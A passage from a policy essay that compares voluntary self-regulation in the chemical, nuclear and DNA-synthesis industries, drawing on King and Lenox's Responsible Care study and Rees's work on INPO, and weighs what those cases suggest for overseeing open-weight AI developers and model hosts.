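The American chemical industry provides better evidence on whether voluntary standards change what companies do. Its trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply during the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All members had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices.

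The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but didn't say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the results. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

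King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database in which American factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of these companies were in Responsible Care at any time, and the rest were the comparison group. Members were larger on average and owned about a third of the facilities.

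King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit. They subtracted this estimate from each facility's actual emissions to get its score, so that companies weren't judged unfairly for being large or making dirtier products. They then averaged the scores for each company, giving more weight to larger facilities, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

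Members started out dirtier than other companies of similar size in the same lines of business, and then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this stricter test could detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme made members worse, but are more confident that it didn't make them improve faster than non-members.

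The whole industry cut toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a study of members alone could have made the programme look very successful. Non-members started to improve faster after 1990, while members kept to about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at first.

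Voluntary AI commitments could likewise become what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", letting a company with a poor record join, look much like the others and avoid outside pressure. The Frontier Model Forum reduces this risk by admitting only developers with published safety guidelines, but this excludes many of the developers whose practices most need to improve. More companies made the Seoul commitments, but not all kept them.

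By 2002 the chemical association had replaced its codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing in a trade magazine, praised the programme's "mandatory compliance and auditing features". An outsider's inspection is better evidence than a chief executive's signature, but an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without showing that it pollutes less. Neither account measures whether emissions fell faster because of these changes.

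A voluntary safety body could avoid part of this problem for open-weight models by setting a standard for results, such as how a model performs after hostile fine-tuning. Outsiders could repeat the test on the published weights, whereas King and Lenox had no comparable way to test a chemical plant.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO greatly improved safety. As the title suggests, a serious accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a strong reason to care how well the others ran their reactors.

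The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to inspect each plant, including experienced staff from other operators, who know what to look for and can take good ideas home. Chief executives see how their plants compare with others, which embarrasses those at the bottom. The industry's mutual insurer adds a financial incentive by requiring INPO membership and basing its charges partly on inspection results. American law also requires every reactor owner to contribute to compensation after a sufficiently serious accident at any plant.

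There were few operators, and regulation limited competition between them, so they had less to lose by sharing information than rival AI companies would. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backed INPO. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the commission INPO's assessment of a plant. The commission then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

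It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to the improvement, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and serious accidents are too rare to compare before and after. The case does suggest that a voluntary body can be strict with its members when one member's failure would hurt them all and a regulator can act on the body's findings.

Open-weight developers could copy the peer inspections. Engineers from several companies could try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities before release, under an agreement protecting trade secrets. The insurance would be harder to copy, because common open-weight licences disclaim responsibility for what users do, and a developer doesn't normally pay when another company's model causes harm. But the developers do share the risk that a disaster involving one model could lead governments to restrict all of them. This might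 be a good reason to form their own association, although companies that expect their competitors to behave well could still leave the work to their competitors.

### Conditions for effective self-regulation

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later listed three features of successful programmes: pressure from outside groups or a possible regulator, impartial checks on members, and a way to revise the rules. The nuclear case suggests that having few suppliers with a shared interest in one another's safety also helps. The table compares the industries on the conditions that matter most for open-weight models.

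| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | DNA suppliers | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes | No, about 1,500 | Roughly 200 for gene-length DNA | Few make leading models, but many can modify them |
| Identifiable members | Yes | Yes | Yes, but benchtop users are harder to track | Original developers usually are, but people who modify models often aren't |
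| Sanctions | Inspection results affect insurance and can reach the regulator | Expulsion, never used | Loss of federally funded customers from 2027 | Exclusion from a body, or removal by a host |
| Public authority in reserve | A dedicated regulator | Pollution laws, but no regulator enforcing the codes | Partial in the United States | Varies by country |

Open-weight development comes closest to meeting these conditions before a new leading model is released. Only a few companies can train such a model, and most are identifiable and subject to a government that could stop them. A voluntary body that included these developers, tested their models and could report a bad result to the relevant government might work somewhat like INPO. But Chinese companies would need to join and Chinese officials would need to be willing to act on the results, and no existing body meets all of these requirements.

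The conditions that support voluntary oversight in other fields largely disappear once a model's weights are released. Thousands of people can modify the model without identifying themselves, and expelling the original developer from an association wouldn't affect them. Model hosts and cloud companies are fewer and easier to identify, so a voluntary body may do better to recruit them than to look for everyone who fine-tunes a model. If large customers agreed to use only certified hosts, the threat of losing their business could give the body a way to enforce its rules.

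The other industries also deal in physical things, so a regulator can shut a reactor, inspectors can return to a chemical plant, and police can seize a DNA synthesiser. A laboratory can copy DNA once it has some, but it must first obtain or make the sequence. Each new order gives a supplier another chance to refuse. An improved screening database can therefore stop later dangerous orders, whereas an improved safety test has no effect on model files that people have already downloaded.

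AI companies can still support controls on the physical goods needed for misuse. Screening DNA orders can stop someone who gets instructions from an open-weight model, whoever published the model. The screening software needs constant updating, since biological design tools from around 2023 could already rewrite dangerous protein sequences so that it missed them. Developers have since improved the software, and in laboratory tests on harmless proteins, sequences altered in this way didn't reliably keep their function. Most hacking has no equivalent checkpoint, because the attacker doesn't need to order any materials.
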